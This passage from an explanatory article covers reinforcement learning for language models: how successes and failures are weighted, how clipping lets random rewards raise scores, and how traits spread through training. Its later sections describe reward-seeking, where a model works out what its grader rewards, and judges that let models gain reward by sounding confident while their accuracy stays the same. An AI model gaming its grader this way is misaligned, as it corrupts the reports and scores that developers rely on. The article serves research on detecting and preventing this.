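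The change is small. If half the answers are right, a success gets a push of +1.1 and a failure gets −0.9. On questions the model never gets right, every wrong answer gets a push of +0.1. This makes the model slightly more likely to repeat its old mistakes, which keeps it close to the older version. The sign of the adjustment also matters. *Don't Let Gains FADE* lists the recommended setting as 0.01 above the average, but Arnal and colleagues found that their models collapsed at or above the average, and collapsed sooner at higher levels.

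The benefit was more mixed in a later comparison, reported in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026). Arnal and colleagues' method averaged 48.4% across seven maths tests, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. It did better than GRPO on four tests and worse on three, including AMC23, where it scored 58.8% and GRPO scored 63.3%.

The other approach is to keep the failures but give them less weight as the model becomes less likely to repeat them. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) gave each old success its full weight. They multiplied the weight of each old failure by its current probability divided by its original one, up to a maximum of 1. The wrong answer that went from 40% to 1% would count for 2.5% of its original weight. They trained Llama 3 8B on school maths problems. Plain training on the old answers improved the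 model at first, then left it producing mostly answers without a readable result. Training on old successes alone was stable but gave much lower accuracy than training on both and reducing the weight of failures.

Le Roux and colleagues also varied the share of the total weight given to successes. Accuracy was highest when that share was about 10% to 20%, whether successes made up 10% or 50% of the answers. For the share to be 15% when half the answers are right, each failure has to count nearly six times as much as each success. When only a tenth are right, each success has to count about 1.6 times as much as each failure. This suggests that developers should adjust the ratio to the model's success rate instead of keeping it fixed.

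Selecting the training data also improved results. For each problem, the researchers kept one right answer out of 64 and filled the rest of the set with wrong ones. After several rounds of training, the model scored 79.6% on the school maths test, compared with 75.4% when they sampled answers evenly. The method helped less in the early rounds on the harder MATH problems, where right answers were scarce and training needed all of them.

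These results seem to conflict with those of Arnal and colleagues, who found it safer to favour successes. Their method, however, cannot gradually reduce the influence of old failures. Developers who reuse answers without such a correction should favour successes slightly. With the correction, they can make much more use of failures.

The findings on diversity also appear to conflict. Chung and colleagues found that a low reference level made learners commit too early, but Arnal and colleagues found that it kept their answers varied. When a model trains on fresh answers, reinforcing a choice makes the model choose it again, which leads to more reinforcement. An old set of answers doesn't change as the model learns, so that loop can't form, and the pull towards the older version of the model preserves whatever variety that version had.

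### Random rewards that improve a model

GRPO and the related method PPO use clipping to keep the model from changing too much between batches. They compare the current probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) with its probability when the model wrote the answer. With a typical limit of 20%, a token that has become 20% more likely gets no further upward push, and one that has become 20% less likely gets no further downward push.

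Clipping can give training a direction even when the rewards are random, because on balance it favours what the model already tends to do. Random rewards push a token's probability up and down equally often. If the limits are 20% above and below the starting probability, a token that starts at 1% reaches its upper limit at 1.2%, and beyond that only downward pushes count. A token that starts at 90% can't become 20% more likely, so it never reaches an upper limit. It can reach the lower one, at 72%, and below that only upward pushes count.

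In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on several kinds of reward and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Accuracy started at 49.4% and rose by 29.1 percentage points when they rewarded right answers, 24.1 when they rewarded only certain wrong answers, and 21.4 when they rewarded answers at random.

The random rewards worked by making a useful habit more common. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 96%. Making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. Llama and OLMo models, which had no such useful habit, mostly gained nothing from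 random rewards or got worse.

When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, although it still rose or fell by chance in individual runs. The 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards* presents clipping as a likely explanation but allows for others. The abstract of the 2026 conference version states more definitely that clipping can amplify common behaviours even without informative rewards.

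A possible objection is that the model had already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this kind of research to such contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to parts of the network that retrieve memorised answers. However, that second paper treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of its conclusion. Shao and colleagues' results give the objection some support. On AIME 2025, whose questions are too recent for the model to have seen, rewards based on something other than the right answers changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

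Contamination may not fully explain why random rewards can improve a model. Chen (2026) reports in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that they can also help in uncontaminated settings. The paper's training data isn't among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. Chen also found that clipping under random rewards makes outputs less varied, but that less variety alone isn't enough to improve a model.

Another problem, according to Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, is that some studies compare trained models with starting scores that are too low. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few examples or asked to reason step by step. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to prompts and that even irrelevant placeholder text can raise its score.

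Whatever the cause, a rising test score doesn't show that a model learned from its successes and failures. A developer testing a new pair of multipliers should include random rewards as a control, like the coin-flip judge for Liu's agent, and try more than one family of models. These checks matter more because *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that adjusting a few internal features, mostly related to formatting, recovered about 80% of the gain from training. Much of the gain may therefore come from bringing out abilities the model already had.

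### Which habits spread during training

Writing code was a trait that the rewards didn't target directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how such traits spread with the Price equation, which biologists use to relate a trait's frequency to reproductive success. In the simplest case, each answer's probability grows in proportion to how far its reward is above average. If a share T of the answers have the trait, its average change is then proportional to

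T × (1 − T) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

The trait spreads if answers that have it get more reward, even if the trait isn't the reason. Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in 65% of its answers, and those answers were right more often than the others by 33 percentage points, so training on right answers should make code more common. The share of answers with code did rise at first, but it fell later as the model got better at solving problems in words and the difference in accuracy presumably shrank. With random rewards, answers with and without code get the same reward on average, so the equation can't explain why code spread in that case, and the cause must be clipping or chance.

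Replacing the rewards with α+ for a success and −α− for a failure multiplies the difference by α+ + α−. So on fresh answers, favouring successes changes how fast traits spread but not which ones spread. Soubki and colleagues tested their version of the equation on language models trained with GRPO. Its estimates closely matched the changes they measured, despite the complications of clipping and shared parameters.

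Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, similarly aims to find the training pressures that spread harmful traits, so that developers can change the training instead of correcting the model afterwards. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training methods.

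One such trait is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and produces it. A trick that works in one kind of task becomes more common only when the model trains on that kind of task, but reward-seeking can earn reward in all of them. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely, even if it starts out very rare.

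*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) looked for this trait in four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. The researchers expected later versions to be more sensitive to their beliefs about their grader. This expectation fits earlier work they cite on the same training run, in which the model reasoned about its grader more often as training went on.

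### When a judge supplies the rewards

Zhu, Arnal, Le Roux, Shao and their colleagues trained on maths problems with checkable answers, and Chung and colleagues used options with known payoffs. None tested unequal multipliers with a language model as the judge. The algebra still gives some guidance, because it applies to any reward. With fresh answers, training raises how often the judge passes answers, which may differ from how often they are right.

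Suppose the judge passes every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones. If f is the same for all wrong answers to a question, the average update is (1 − f) times what accurate rewards would give. A judge that passes 40% of wrong answers then slows learning to 60% of its normal speed but doesn't change its direction. The same judge does much more harm in a skill library with a fixed cut-off, where it can prevent bad skills from ever being removed.

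The danger is a judge that passes some kinds of wrong answers more often than others. Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident and half don't, and 30% of each kind are right. If the judge passes every right answer, 60% of the confident wrong answers and 20% of the other wrong ones, it passes 72% of confident answers and 44% of the rest. Training will then make the model sound confident more often, even though confident answers are no more likely to be right. Zhou's experiment with Qwen3-4B, described earlier, shows how far this can go, since the judge passed more and more answers while accuracy stayed the same.

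Training on failures alone wouldn't solve this. It would never directly reinforce a wrong answer that the judge had accepted. But each time it penalised a wrong answer that the judge had rejected, some of the lost probability would go to wrong answers that the judge accepts. The average update on newly generated answers would be the same as when training on successes alone.

A developer with a lenient judge should therefore improve the judge before adjusting the multipliers, for example by training it on problems with known answers. Le Roux and colleagues used their method to train Llama 3 8B to check solutions to MATH problems, which raised its accuracy from 33% to 71% and cut its unreadable verdicts from 34% to 1%. The developer can also compare false passes across traits such as confidence, length and formatting, because any trait that leads to more false passes is likely to become more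 common.
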